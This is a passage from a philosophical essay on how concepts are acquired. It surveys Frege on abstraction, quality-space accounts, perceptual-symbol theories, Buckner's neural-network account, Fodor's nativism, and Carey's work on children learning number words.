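4. So we do not get TWO by turning the cats into units.

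Frege returned to the cats ten years later, when he reviewed Edmund Husserl's *Philosophy of Arithmetic*. He pretended that inattention could change things. If we stop attending to the cats' colours, they become colourless but still sit side by side. If we stop attending to their posture, they no longer sit, though they have taken up no other posture. Then we ignore where they are. In the end each cat has become a something with no content, and these two somethings are supposed to differ, though Frege could not easily see how.

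The joke is a little unfair to anyone who reads abstraction as selective attention. On that reading the cats stay as they were, and there are two of them however little the child notices. Frege had said as much in the *Foundations*: the cats don't lose their colours when we stop thinking about them. But what does the child attend to when she has ignored colour, posture and place? The only thing left seems to be that one cat is not the other. This is no sensed quality of either cat, and it is equally true of two thoughts or two proofs, which have no look or location. And a child who can already think "here is a cat, and here is a cat that is not the same one" can think that there are at least two cats, so there is little left for abstraction to add. (Frege's own view was that a statement of number says something about a concept.)

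Frege's dilemma refutes only one account of units, so pairs of blocks may still play a part in how children learn TWO. Perhaps a child who never encountered two of anything would not learn it. If so, the blocks help her in some way other than by containing a feature called "two" that she can isolate.

### A defence that gives up some of Locke

In *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* (2012), Laurence and Margolis accept that Locke's account of abstraction cannot work and propose a version that can. They ask how a learner who acquires the concept WHITE from snowballs represents the snowballs before having that concept, and consider four answers Locke could give.

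Suppose someone tries to form the concept WHITE by abstracting from snowballs she has seen. If she represents each snowball's features, with representations such as COLD, SPHERICAL and WHITE, then she has general representations before she abstracts, and WHITE is probably one of them. If she represents each snowball only as THIS or THAT, she has no basis for grouping them. A list of the snowballs she has seen would not cover new ones or pick out whiteness rather than coldness.

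Perhaps, then, she represents this snowball's own whiteness, an individual that nothing else can share, which philosophers call a trope. She then has to see that this whiteness is like another snowball's. She does not yet have a general concept of similarity, and it would not help her, because the two are similar in countless ways. So she has to represent the particular likeness between these two whitenesses, which is another trope. When she sees a third white thing, a sheet of paper, there are three likenesses between pairs. She must represent how those likenesses are alike, which takes three more, and so on without end. No finite mind can represent all of these tropes, even if an infinite series of them may be acceptable in metaphysics.

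The remaining option is a single representation without parts, THIS-IS-COLD-SPHERICAL-WHITE. A mind that worked like this would need a new representation for every combination of features, and only 100 features give 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. The representation also has no separate part for whiteness, so the learner has no way to focus on it.

Laurence and Margolis conclude that some general representations are innate. They think this is the best explanation but concede that they have not proved it. An alternative is that a learner's contact with white things might cause her to have the concept WHITE without any earlier representations. They find this mysterious, and hard to distinguish from the view that WHITE was innate and the white things triggered it. This is perhaps the least secure part of their case, because a detailed account of such a causal process,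 in a brain or an artificial neural network, could remove the mystery.

Their own proposal adapts W. V. Quine's 1969 account of how people learn words. It combines three things: fine-grained representations, for example of exact shades; a measure of similarity that orders these into a "quality space", in which similar shades lie close together; and some process that selects a region of the space. A child who sees snow, milk and paper represents the shade of each. She learns from other people's corrections which shades count as white, and forms a new representation that covers the region containing those shades and excludes the others.

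The process isn't circular, because a representation of one exact shade is not WHITE, even though it is general and applies to anything of that shade. Laurence and Margolis suggest that WHITE could be a new symbol that becomes active whenever the representation of any shade in the region does, so learning it would give the child a new simple concept. Alternatively, WHITE could be a long disjunction, *this shade or that shade or that one*. They lean towards the new symbol, which would be easier to use in thought.

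On this account, many animals probably abstract, though Locke denied it. In 1976, Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing trees. The birds had to accept a picture that showed only the top corner of a tree in the background, and reject one with a leafy stalk of celery in the foreground.

Abstraction of this kind gives no special support to empiricism. How much is innate depends on how the quality space starts out, and the evidence about colour is mixed. The Berinmo of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour terms, one of which covers yellow and many shades that English speakers call green, which suggests that the boundaries depend on language. But Bornstein, Kessen and Weiskopf found in 1976 that four-month-old infants who had grown bored with a blue light of 480 nanometres looked longer at a green one of 510 than at a blue one of 450, although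 both were equally far from the original. Infants of that age know no colour words, so some boundaries in the space may be innate. Terry Regier and colleagues also found that, across 110 languages of nonindustrialised societies, the best examples of colour terms clustered around the best examples of English "black", "white", "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue".

### How far the defence reaches

The quality space partly explains how the child gets RED from the ball, the book and the scarf. Their shades lie close together in her colour space, while their shapes lie far apart in whatever space orders shapes. She doesn't have to judge that they are alike in colour, because the ordering is built into how she represents them. But the three objects don't determine which region to mark off, since CRIMSON, RED and COLOURED may all cover them. To settle on RED, she needs more examples, corrections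 from other people, or boundaries that were there from the start.

Cassirer could fairly claim that he was right that abstraction presupposes a principle of order, since the similarity measure is such a principle. But defenders of abstraction can answer his claim that likeness has no effect until thought recognises it, because a pigeon's quality space can group shades together whether or not the pigeon recognises them as alike.

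Sellars's objection is harder to answer. He would grant that the child has states that vary with the shade in front of her, but deny that these states make her aware of anything as being of that shade. Laurence and Margolis allow that the starting representations may be nonconceptual, and they leave aside what it takes to possess a concept. So their account may explain how a pigeon or a child comes to represent white things in general. But someone who thinks that having the concept WHITE also requires being able to reason with it will say that the account doesn't explain how either acquires the concept.

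Geach's problem about COLOURED looks much easier on this approach. The child marks off a large region for COLOURED and a smaller one inside it for RED. The ball's shade falls within both, so she no longer has to find two features in the ball and separate them. Likewise, the lemon's single shade lies in the region for lemon-yellow and in the larger one for yellow. CHROMATIC COLOUR is the region that leaves out black, white and the greys.

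Relations are a less certain case. Laurence and Margolis suggest that abstraction might yield representations of spatial relations, so a child could perhaps acquire the concept ABOVE by marking off a region in a space of arrangements. But those arrangements would already have to distinguish a cup above a saucer from a saucer above a cup, so the input would already include the direction that Geach's opponents have to explain.

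For number, Laurence and Margolis mention a different process, which the psychologist Susan Carey calls bootstrapping. Children first learn to recite the count words as a meaningless routine and pick up the meanings of the first few. Much later they see an analogy between moving to the next word and adding one thing to a set. Reciting comes first in this account, as it does in Geach's, and nobody has to turn cats into units, so Frege's dilemma doesn't apply.

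Quality spaces do not seem to help explain the concepts NOT and OR. A child could learn a region that contains every shade except the reds, but that would give her only NOT-RED, and NOT combines with any thought, including thoughts about numbers or next Tuesday. If WHITE is a disjunction of shades, abstraction itself relies on something that works like OR to produce that concept.

### What is left of the abstraction premise

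The premise was that having a concept requires having abstracted it from sensed particulars. Laurence and Margolis defend abstraction but reject this premise, because they think every creature that abstracts starts with general representations it did not abstract. An abstractionist could reserve the word "concept" for what abstraction produces, which would exclude those starting representations. But NOT and OR would still be counterexamples, and TWO probably would be too. A system without senses might lack these concepts for some other reason, but the fact that it never abstracted them would not show that it lacks them.

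The premise is more plausible if it is limited to concepts like RED. A being with a human colour space but no eyes would never have seen samples of red, so it could not have learned where RED ends. But the conclusion still depends on how much is innate. If the infants in the 1976 experiment were born with a boundary between blue and green, a being with the same boundary would have the two categories without having seen anything, and anyone defending the premise would have to explain why these categories are not the concepts BLUE and GREEN.

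The process that Laurence and Margolis describe needs fine-grained representations, a measure of how similar they are, and a way of marking off regions of similar ones, none of which requires eyes or ears. Their examples are mostly perceptual, but a program that receives chess positions as strings of symbols could have all three. It might group together positions in which one piece attacks two others at once, and so form something like the chess player's concept FORK without ever having seen a board.

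## Concepts built from stored perception

Barsalou and Prinz think that human concepts are made of stored perceptual material, so that a person who thinks about cars reuses some of the brain activity from when she perceived cars. The philosopher Cameron Buckner instead looks for a mechanism that could carry out the abstraction Locke described, and thinks he has found one in computer programs that recognise images.

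### From a parked car to CAR

Most cognitive scientists of the late twentieth century thought the brain translates what it perceives into amodal symbols, which resemble the things they stand for no more than the word "chair" resembles a chair. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, denies that any complete translation takes place. He thinks the brain stores records of perceptual activity, which he calls perceptual symbols, in the same systems that produced the activity, and then uses those records to think.

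Suppose a woman looks closely at a car for the first time. Cells in her visual system respond to its edges, colours and shapes. When she attends to a door, her brain stores a record of the activity that represents the door, and much less of the other activity. As she walks round the car, opens the bonnet and sits inside, her brain stores more records and links them by where each part belongs. Barsalou calls the linked records a frame. The frame can include the feel of the pedal under her foot and the roar when she presses it.

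A second car reminds her of the first. The memory directs her attention to the same places, so she adds the second car's doors to the same part of the frame, and perhaps adds an aerial that the first car lacked. Later, when no car is in sight, parts of the frame can reactivate her visual, auditory and motor areas. This reactivation is a simulation of a car. Simulations are sketchy and vary from one occasion to the next. The frame and the simulations it can produce make up a "simulator", which Barsalou identifies with the concept CAR.

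A simulator does more than a photograph because the woman can use it to classify things and draw inferences. She classifies an object as a car if her simulator for cars can produce a good enough simulation of it. As an example of inference, someone who wants to hide her face from a person entering a restaurant can simulate holding up a newspaper, then a matchbook, and work out that only the newspaper will cover it.

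Barsalou's perceptual symbols are not mental images, so he can answer Berkeley's argument about triangles. One brain cell can respond to a line of any length, and another can respond to a corner of any angle. Three such line detectors, suitably connected to three such corner detectors, would represent triangles in general.

Barsalou has less of an answer to Cassirer. His theory relies on attention to select the door or the colour, and he acknowledges that it does not explain why attention selects some features over others, or how the mind divides the world into categories. He adds that every other theory of knowledge has the same gap. That is a fair point against his rivals, but simulators still don't solve the problem of the ball, the book and the scarf.

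Barsalou tries to explain logical concepts through introspection, which he counts as a kind of perception. A person can attend to her own act of comparing two things, ignore what she was comparing, and store a record of the act. He bases negation on comparisons that fail. For example, someone simulates a cat on the mat, compares the simulation with the bare mat she sees, and finds that they don't match. This improves on looking for a "not" in the scene. But a person who thinks "If the book is not red, it is mine" hasn't compared anything with the book. She would have to simulate a failed comparison, and Barsalou would have to explain how her simulation represents the comparison as having failed rather than succeeded.

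Barsalou's main argument against amodal symbols is that they would be redundant. Nobody has explained how the brain would translate perceptions into them, or how they would then connect with things in the world. One could link an amodal symbol DOG to stored perceptions of dogs, but then, he argues, those perceptions could serve as the concept without the symbol. This argument is persuasive only if stored perceptions can serve every purpose people use concepts for, including being combined into new thoughts.

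Prinz's theory, set out in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), is similar. A person has a large network of perceptual representations of dogs in long-term memory. When she thinks about dogs, she brings part of it into working memory, the limited store that holds what she is thinking about at the moment. Prinz calls this part a "proxytype" because it stands in for dogs in her thinking. She might use the look of a husky when she thinks about sledges and the sound of barking when she thinks about burglars.

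This explains why people think about dogs so differently on different occasions, but it raises the question of why these thoughts all contain the same concept. Barsalou answers that the same simulator produced them. Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, thinks this is not enough. He proposes that every thought about dogs includes both a single abstracted representation of dogs, which is stored permanently, and a representation of some particular dog.

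### How a network learns CHAIR

Barsalou describes his theory as a high-level sketch and leaves its computational details to others. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, a paper of 2018, offers a working mechanism for one part of the empiricist story. His example is the convolutional neural network, a program in which many layers of simple units pass numbers forward, and in which training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Chairs are a good test because they look so different from different angles. Here is how such a network could come to recognise one in a photograph:

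1. The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue.
2. The network slides a filter, a small grid of numbers, across the photograph. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by those underneath and adds the results. One filter gives a high total wherever there is a vertical edge, such as the side of a chair leg, and others respond to edges at other angles. Totals below a threshold go no further.
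3. A pooling unit takes the results from several neighbouring filter units and passes on only the highest. The network now registers an edge in roughly this place, but has dropped some detail about exactly where it is or how it is tilted.
4. The next filters work on this simplified map and respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. After more pooling, later filters respond to larger shapes, such as a seat with a back.
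5. A final layer uses these late features to decide whether the photograph contains a chair.

Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction". A chair seen from the front may be more similar, pixel by pixel, to a table seen from the front than to the same chair seen from above. Each pair of layers reduces the influence of position, size and angle on which images count as similar. By the end, views of chairs lie close together in one region and views of tables in another.

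Buckner thinks pooling supplies the step Locke could not explain, a simple method for leaving out what differs between examples. He also uses the final region to make sense of Locke's triangle. The region can cover triangles of every kind without being a triangle, so nobody has to picture an impossible figure.

Hume had a different problem, because he attributed our ability to call suitable examples to mind to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Buckner suggests that a mind could run the transformations backwards, from a point in the region to a particular example. By 2015, researchers had built a network that generated pictures of chairs, including new ones, from many angles. Pooling discards details in a recognising network, so a generating network has to do more than reverse the process. It has to supply likely details, either from general assumptions about images or through extra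 layers trained for the purpose.

The chair recognisers of the time were impressive but far from perfect. Buckner reports that various networks labelled chairs with an accuracy of 50 to 70 per cent on a standard test. The test had 11,530 training and validation images and 20 kinds of object, of which chairs were the hardest.

More recent work supports the idea that abstraction increases from layer to layer, but not that it depends on filters and pooling. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that representations of shape became more abstract through the layers of DINOv3, an image model with a different design, the transformer. It also reports that, on recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, simple classifiers trained to detect whether an object was natural, and whether it had limbs, generalised better in the later area.

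Someone who already had the concept CHAIR labelled the chair network's training photographs, so the network arguably gets its principle of comparison from people. This does not distinguish it from human learners, because a child also hears which things her parents call chairs. The network's design matters too, since pooling builds in the assumption that an object's exact position doesn't affect what kind of thing it is. Buckner accepts this. He thinks no serious empiricist believes in a completely blank slate, and that the dispute is over whether the built-in machinery is general or specialised for particular subjects. Filters and pooling are general, because the same ones help with chairs, cats and tables.

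It is less clear that the network ends up with a concept. Buckner claims only that it has a representation of a category, and leaves aside whether this meets the shared, objective standards of correctness that Frege required of concepts. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) contrasts his position with Florian Boge's view that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but do not capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

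Adversarial examples give some support to Boge. These are images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but that a network misclassifies with high confidence. A network that classifies a slightly altered image of a chair as an ostrich does not distinguish chairs from other things the way people do. Buckner replies that such images are unnatural, and that a model of how mammals abstract can leave them out. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain ordinary vision, but it does not show that the network has the concept CHAIR.

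Buckner is also cautious about number and logic. He doubts that filters and pooling alone could discover number as what stays the same across every arrangement of a group, and suggests that a network might need extra components, such as one that works like "every". His later book is more ambitious. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, he argues that suitably arranged networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties and fit what the historical empiricists said about the mind.

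Transformational abstraction does not require visual input. Buckner's other main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It received board positions in symbolic form, and its networks found patterns that stay the same when one rotates or reflects the board. So the process can run on any input with a suitable structure, but a system without any input would need innate material to work on.

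### Do people think with their senses?

Psychologists have tested Barsalou's and Prinz's claims about people. Some of Barsalou's evidence comes from brain injuries. Damage to visual areas tends to disrupt thinking about things people know mainly by sight, such as birds, while damage to areas for movement and touch tends to disrupt thinking about tools.

Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou tested a more precise prediction in 2003. In perception, people respond more slowly when they switch from one sense to another, for example from a sound to a light. If people simulate the properties they think about, they should show the same delay when they are only thinking. Participants read the name of a thing and a property, and judged whether the thing could have that property. They were slower to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that cranberries can be tart than after confirming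 that leaves can rustle. They saw only words, and nobody told them to imagine anything. In a second experiment, the researchers found that associations between words for properties of the same sense did not explain the delay.

A result about movement has held up much worse in replication. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002 that understanding a sentence affects how people move. Participants judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after reading that someone had given them something. Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a large replication in 2022, after registering their plan in advance. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. They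 tested only one version of the experiment, but it had been among the best-known evidence that people use their motor systems to understand language.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested people born with absent or severely shortened arms, who cannot simulate reaching or grasping by reusing their own arm movements. Across eight experiments, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered other people's arm actions about as efficiently as the comparison group. In 2023 they reported an exception. When participants saw actions only as a few moving points of light, those born without arms were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Motor simulation may therefore help when the view is poor without being necessary for ordinary understanding.

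A defender of Barsalou could say that these participants simulate grasping visually. That may be true, and it fits his claim that simulators draw on many senses. But it would mean that someone can have the concept GRASP without the motor part, so the motor part is not essential to it.

Some people have little or no visual imagery, which is called aphantasia. Jianghao Liu and Paolo Bartolomeo (2023) compared 44 of them with people who had typical or unusually vivid imagery, using tasks about shapes, colours, faces and locations that were not in view. The people with aphantasia were as accurate as the others, but slower. So a person can apparently know what colour something is and reason about its shape without picturing it.

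In 1999 Barsalou suggested that people with aphantasia use perceptual symbols like everyone else but are not conscious of them. A brain-imaging study that Shuai Chang and colleagues published in 2025 gives this some support. The researchers could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. Barsalou's theory would lead one to expect this activity to resemble the activity when the same people saw the patterns, but it did not. Like people born without arms, people with aphantasia have working senses, so they are not examples of thinkers who have never perceived anything.

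### Using perception and being made of it

In 2007 the philosopher Edouard Machery argued that experiments like these, even when they replicate, could not establish that concepts are perceptual, because perception can affect a task without being what the concept is made of. If someone asks how many windows your house has, you will probably picture the house and count. Even those who think the concept HOUSE is an amodal symbol agree that people can use imagery in this way.

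Machery adds that a theory of what concepts are made of predicts reaction times only if it also says how people process them. Suppose the mind stored amodal facts about sounds in one place and amodal facts about tastes in another. Switching from the taste of cranberries to the sound of blenders would then take extra time, even though the facts themselves were not perceptual. He also objects to generalising from a few cases, because even if BLENDER turned out to be perceptual, it would not follow that TWO is.

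Barsalou replied to arguments of this kind that amodal theories can explain any result after the fact, and that a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result in advance. He and his colleagues predicted the switching delay, for example, which an amodal theorist probably would not have done. But by the same standard, his theory should lose credit when a prediction fails, as the one about hand movements did. His reply also does not address the objection about generalising.

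The evidence seems to support a mixed view. Chalmers, citing a recent review by Barbara Kaup and colleagues, says the current consensus is that both modality-specific and amodal representations play central roles in human thought. He adds that the evidence strongly favours amodal representations in abstract domains such as mathematics. If so, even in people some concepts are not perceptual, though RED may be.

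### Fodor's pet fish

The philosopher Jerry Fodor didn't think it held even for RED, at least in one version. A "recognitional" concept is one that a person has partly because she can recognise instances of it. RED looks like an obvious example, since someone who could not tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one by its colour might seem to lack the concept. In a 1998 paper, *There Are No Recognitional Concepts, Not Even RED*, Fodor argued against this from the way concepts combine:

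1. People build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Someone who has PET and FISH, and can combine concepts, thereby has what she needs for PET FISH.
2. Suppose that having a concept consists partly in being able to recognise good examples of it in good conditions. A dog on a lead is a good example of a pet, and a trout is a good example of a fish.
3. Someone could recognise good examples of pets and good examples of fish without being able to recognise good examples of pet fish. A goldfish is an excellent pet fish, but it is not a typical pet or a typical fish.
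4. So abilities to recognise things do not combine as concepts do, and they are not part of what it is to have a concept.

Since RED combines with other concepts in the same way, the conclusion applies to RED as well.

Critics can accept that recognitional abilities don't combine and still reject the conclusion. If a woman can recognise pets and can recognise fish, and understands that a pet fish is both, she has the concept PET FISH even if she doesn't know what a typical one looks like. Her recognitional abilities may be part of what gives her PET and FISH, but she doesn't need a further ability to recognise pet fish in order to combine them. To block this reply, Fodor needs to show that simple and complex concepts must have the same sort of possession condition, and it is not obvious why they must.

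Prinz has a different reply, based on how people actually combine concepts. He thinks that a person combining PET and FISH first searches her memory for things stored under both headings, and so finds goldfish. She builds a new representation out of the parts only if this search fails, as it might for PET WALRUS. This explains why people know what pet fish are typically like, but it means that people combine concepts through some process other than recognition.

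If Fodor is right, being unable to recognise red things does not by itself prevent a system without eyes from having the concept RED, though the system might lack it for another reason, such as having nothing that connects its symbol to the colour. If his critics are right, having RED may require the ability to recognise red things, but this requirement does not apply to concepts such as NOT, which have no instances to recognise.

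### Concepts as an interface

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) keeps much of Barsalou's account of simulation but does not accept that concepts consist of perceptual material. He distinguishes a concept from the information it gives a person access to. For Shea, a concept is an element of conscious deliberation that a person can freely combine with others. Using a concept lets the person draw on many special-purpose systems, such as those that control movement, keep track of places, estimate rewards or anticipate how other people will feel.

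He asks his readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. They have never seen one, but they can combine the concepts at once and then picture the crab moving downhill, perhaps with its gown flapping. They can also work out what it does with its claws. The general-purpose concepts make the new combination possible, and the special-purpose systems supply the unstated details.

Shea calls concepts "plug-and-play" devices because of this role. He doesn't call the special-purpose systems modality-specific, because some, such as the brain's map of space, don't belong to any one sense. On his view, it is unsurprising that thinking about blenders involves hearing. Machery's point also holds, because a concept can use a perceptual system without being made of perception.

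The philosopher Sarah Fisher asked what this implies for language models. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees with her that these models lack many of the systems that people use for simulation. They do not seem to have sensorimotor representations or a map of space, and it is unclear whether they represent anything as good or bad. So they cannot simulate in the way people do, although engineers might add some of these systems. Shea suggests that colour may be an exception. If a language model learns from text which colours are similar, it may have a representation of colour space in which it could run simulations, though it is hard to say whether these would count as sensory.

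Shea treats "concept" as a theoretical term that one can define more or less demandingly, and he does not conclude that language models have no concepts. On a narrow definition, having concepts takes only the ability to combine representations for general purposes, which young children, some computational systems and perhaps some animals have. On a richer definition, it also takes working memory, control over attention and access to varied stores of information. Meeting only the narrow definition does not give a system the powerful kind of thinking that people do with their concepts. Neither definition explicitly requires having had senses, but a system without them would have to get its stores of information from somewhere else and would lack whatever only the senses could provide.

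## Concepts that do not come from experience

A system without senses would not need an outside source for any information it had from the start. In his *New Essays*, a reply to Locke written around 1704, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accepts, with one exception, the old saying that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. The exception is "the intellect itself". He thinks the soul contains ideas that the senses could not have supplied, including BEING, SUBSTANCE, ONE, SAME and CAUSE. In his view, we find these ideas by reflecting on ourselves, since each of us is a being and is one thing.

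Leibniz also argues from truths that could not be otherwise. Someone who measures the angles of a thousand triangles has good evidence that a triangle's angles always add up to two right angles, but not that they must. To know that they must, she needs a proof, and Leibniz thinks the proof comes from the understanding alone. An empiricist can agree about the proof and still say she got the concept TRIANGLE by looking at triangles, so the argument supports innate knowledge more directly than innate concepts.

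Leibniz held that even our most abstract thoughts need something perceptible to accompany them, if only letters or sounds, so he did not conclude that people could think without senses.

### What "innate" can mean

Locke objected that young children show no sign of having the ideas philosophers call innate. He added that if "innate" means only that children are *able* to acquire an idea, then every idea is innate. Leibniz replied by comparing the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve any figure from a plain block, but the veins in some blocks already mark out one figure, although he still has to work to uncover it. Leibniz thought innate ideas were like these veins, more than a bare ability but less than a finished thought. Roinila explains in *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge* that Leibniz calls a concept innate because it does not originate in the senses,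 whether or not we have it at birth.

People now use "innate" in at least three ways. Sometimes they mean "present at birth", but this is a poor guide to what is unlearned. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition* reports that all the human senses except sight begin to work early in gestation, so a newborn could already have learned something from months of hearing. Unlearned traits can also appear after birth, as teeth usually do.

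"Innate" can also mean that experience triggers a concept without supplying its content. Shortening days can trigger a bird's migration, but the bird does not learn from them where to go. Leibniz had something like this in mind when he wrote that external objects "merely rouse up" notions that the soul already contains.

Finally, an innate mechanism specialised for one subject can produce a concept. Suppose children are born with a system for learning about animals, which leads them to expect animals of one kind to share a hidden nature. A girl who sees a tiger at the zoo uses this system to form the concept TIGER. The concept is not innate, but a concept nativist would say that she could not have formed it without the innate system.

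These meanings have different consequences for a system that has never sensed anything. It could have a concept that was present from the start. It could also have a triggered concept, if something other than sensing could trigger it. But a mechanism for learning about animals would be useless without some source of information about them.

### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody learns any basic concept. He had in mind experiments in which a psychologist shows someone a series of coloured shapes and tells her which of them are "flurg". After some mistakes, she picks out the flurg ones every time. Suppose they are the green ones. Did she learn the concept GREEN? Fodor argues that she did not:

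1. Learning a concept from examples means forming a hypothesis about which things fall under it and testing the hypothesis against the examples.
2. The hypothesis that she has to test is that the flurg things are the green things.
3. She cannot think of this hypothesis without using the concept GREEN.
4. So she had GREEN before she learned anything from the examples. She learned only that "flurg" means green.

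If "flurg" had meant "green triangle", she could have put the concept together from GREEN and TRIANGLE, and one might call this learning. But a primitive concept, which has no other concepts as parts, cannot be put together in this way. (By 2008 Fodor had decided that nobody learns complex concepts either, since the learner must use the whole complex concept to state her hypothesis.)

Fodor also thought that most concepts we express in single words are primitive, because attempts to define them fail. For example, the verb "paint" does not just mean "cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders has not painted them. Adding that someone must do it on purpose is not enough either, since Michelangelo deliberately covered his brush with paint when he dipped it, but he did not paint the brush. Fodor concluded that such primitive concepts are innate, and critics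 have teased him ever since for implying that CARBURETTOR is innate. *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) calls his view radical concept nativism.

Other nativists usually argue that children's experience is too limited to explain what they come to know. *Innate Ideas, Nativism* points out that Fodor's argument differs because it concerns what a learner must already have to learn at all. If the argument succeeds, a learner with richer experience would still need it.

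The argument leaves Fodor having to explain why people get the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs, a puzzle he discussed in 1998. If experience merely triggers concepts, a trigger need not resemble what it sets off, so giraffes could have triggered DOORKNOB just as well. Hypothesis testing explains the match easily, since doorknobs are evidence about doorknobs. Fodor answered that being a doorknob is just being the kind of thing that minds like ours come to think about after encountering typical doorknobs. This may be true of doorknobs, but it is hard to believe of tigers, which were a kind before anyone thought about them.

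Most critics deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. A child who learns which shades count as white by marking off a region of her colour space need not think "these are the white ones" to do so. Eric Margolis gave a different sort of example in 1998. A child who sees an unfamiliar animal may store its appearance and assume that other animals belong to the same kind if they share its hidden nature. She can then think about that kind without having tested a hypothesis that used the concept.

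Fodor could reply that these processes cause a child to have a concept without the child *learning* it, which would make the dispute partly about what counts as learning. Whatever we call the processes, they seem to produce primitive concepts that the child did not have before, so the argument does not show that these concepts were there all along. Still, the critics' examples all start from something the child did not learn, such as an ordering of shades or an expectation about animals.

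### Carey and the number words

Susan Carey's *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) gives the best-known account of how a child might acquire concepts that she could not previously express even to herself. Her main example is the whole numbers. She thinks that infants have one system that represents numbers approximately, and another that keeps track of up to three or four objects by using a separate symbol for each. Neither system can represent exactly seven. Children get further, Carey thinks, by bootstrapping:

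1. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" in order, much as she might recite a nonsense rhyme.
2. She learns what "one" means. If someone asks her for one toy fish, she hands over one, but if someone asks for two or five, she grabs a handful.
3. Over the following months she learns "two", then "three", and perhaps "four". She does this by matching each word with a remembered set, such as a pair of objects for "two".
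4. At about three and a half or four, she notices a parallel. The next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it.
5. She extends this to the rest of the list, so "seven" now means one more than six. If someone asks for seven fish, she counts them out.

Carey calls number words placeholders because at first they have an order but little or no meaning for the child. They get their meanings when the child connects the order of the words with the sizes of sets.

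Fodor's followers object at step 4. They argue that the child must already have the concept ONE MORE to notice that the next number word goes with one more thing, and that someone who can think of one, and of one more than any number, has most of what she needs for the whole numbers. Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a related problem in 2006. The first few number words fit the rule that each new word adds one, but they also fit a system that starts again at some point, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. A child who ignores this second possibility may already have some idea of how numbers go on.

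Laurence and Margolis replied in 2008 that the clock problem affects all learning from examples. Every dog a child has met fits both the rule "dogs have four legs" and the rule "dogs have four legs until next Tuesday", yet nobody concludes that the child cannot learn about dogs. Their reply seems right, but it does not answer the objection about ONE MORE. Carey can answer that a child may represent adding one thing to a small set without having a general concept of one more than any number. In that case, bootstrapping extends an ability the child already had rather than creating number from nothing.

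Some evidence suggests that step 5 is a smaller leap than Carey thought. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested children who could count out whatever number they were asked for. Many did not know that adding one thing to a set meant moving up exactly one word in the counting list. Children may learn counting as a procedure first and understand the rule behind it only later.

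### Redrawing the debate

The dispute over Carey's account is largely about how much a child must start with. In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) make this the central question of the whole debate. They reject Fodor's claim that people cannot learn new concepts, but think much of what people use to learn them is innate.

Empiricists such as Buckner also accept some innate machinery. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) therefore ask what is in the "acquisition base", the collection of unlearned psychological structures from which a person ultimately acquires all her concepts. Empiricists think it contains little besides sensory and motor representations and general-purpose ways of learning. Rationalists, or concept nativists, think it also contains abstract representations and learning mechanisms specialised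 for particular subjects.

On this definition, someone can be a concept nativist without believing that any concepts are innate. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that children start with six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, number, shapes, agents and social partners. Each system works largely on its own, so a child cannot freely combine representations from different systems. Under Evans's generality constraint, these representations are therefore not concepts. Margolis and Laurence still count Spelke as a nativist, because the systems are abstract, specialised and unlearned.

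This makes the debate clearer, but it also means that evidence for nativism is not automatically evidence for innate concepts. To show that a creature has an innate concept, one has to show that its unlearned representation is a concept, and philosophers disagree about what makes a representation a concept.

In their book, Laurence and Margolis defend nativism with seven arguments. These draw on what infants can do early in development; animals; concepts found in every culture; what a learner must already be able to represent; how the brain is wired; "prepared" learning, in which a creature learns some things much more readily than others; and quirks of thought and behaviour. They claim that nativism best explains all the evidence together, not that any one argument proves it, so explaining away one experiment does not refute them.

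Margolis and Laurence's argument about what a learner must already represent is related to Fodor's but more modest. They ask how someone who represented only how things are could acquire a concept of what might have been, since she would have no way to formulate it and would not see the point of trying. This is persuasive about MIGHT, though an empiricist could look for an earlier ability that is not yet the concept, such as a baby's surprise when a toy fails to appear.

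Margolis and Laurence also think that Spelke's six systems are too few. They suggest that the acquisition base may also contain structures that are not present at birth, representations that belong to no system, biases in what children notice or remember, and links between systems. Spelke worries that too many innate concepts would make learning harder by giving a child too many combinations to consider. They reply that a child with only sensory concepts could also combine them for ever without reaching the right hypothesis, and that adults have far more concepts than infants and still learn well enough. In their view, further structure helps by limiting which combinations a child tries.

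### Newborns and number

Number is a good test for nativism because it was hard to explain as an abstraction from sensed things. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) tested whether babies 7 to 100 hours old in a Paris maternity hospital could match the number of sounds they heard with the number of objects they saw. In one experiment, each baby listened for two minutes to syllables in groups of 4 or groups of 12. The sounds continued while the baby was shown four pictures in turn, two with 4 objects and two with 12. Observers who did not know which picture was on the screen timed how long the baby looked at it.

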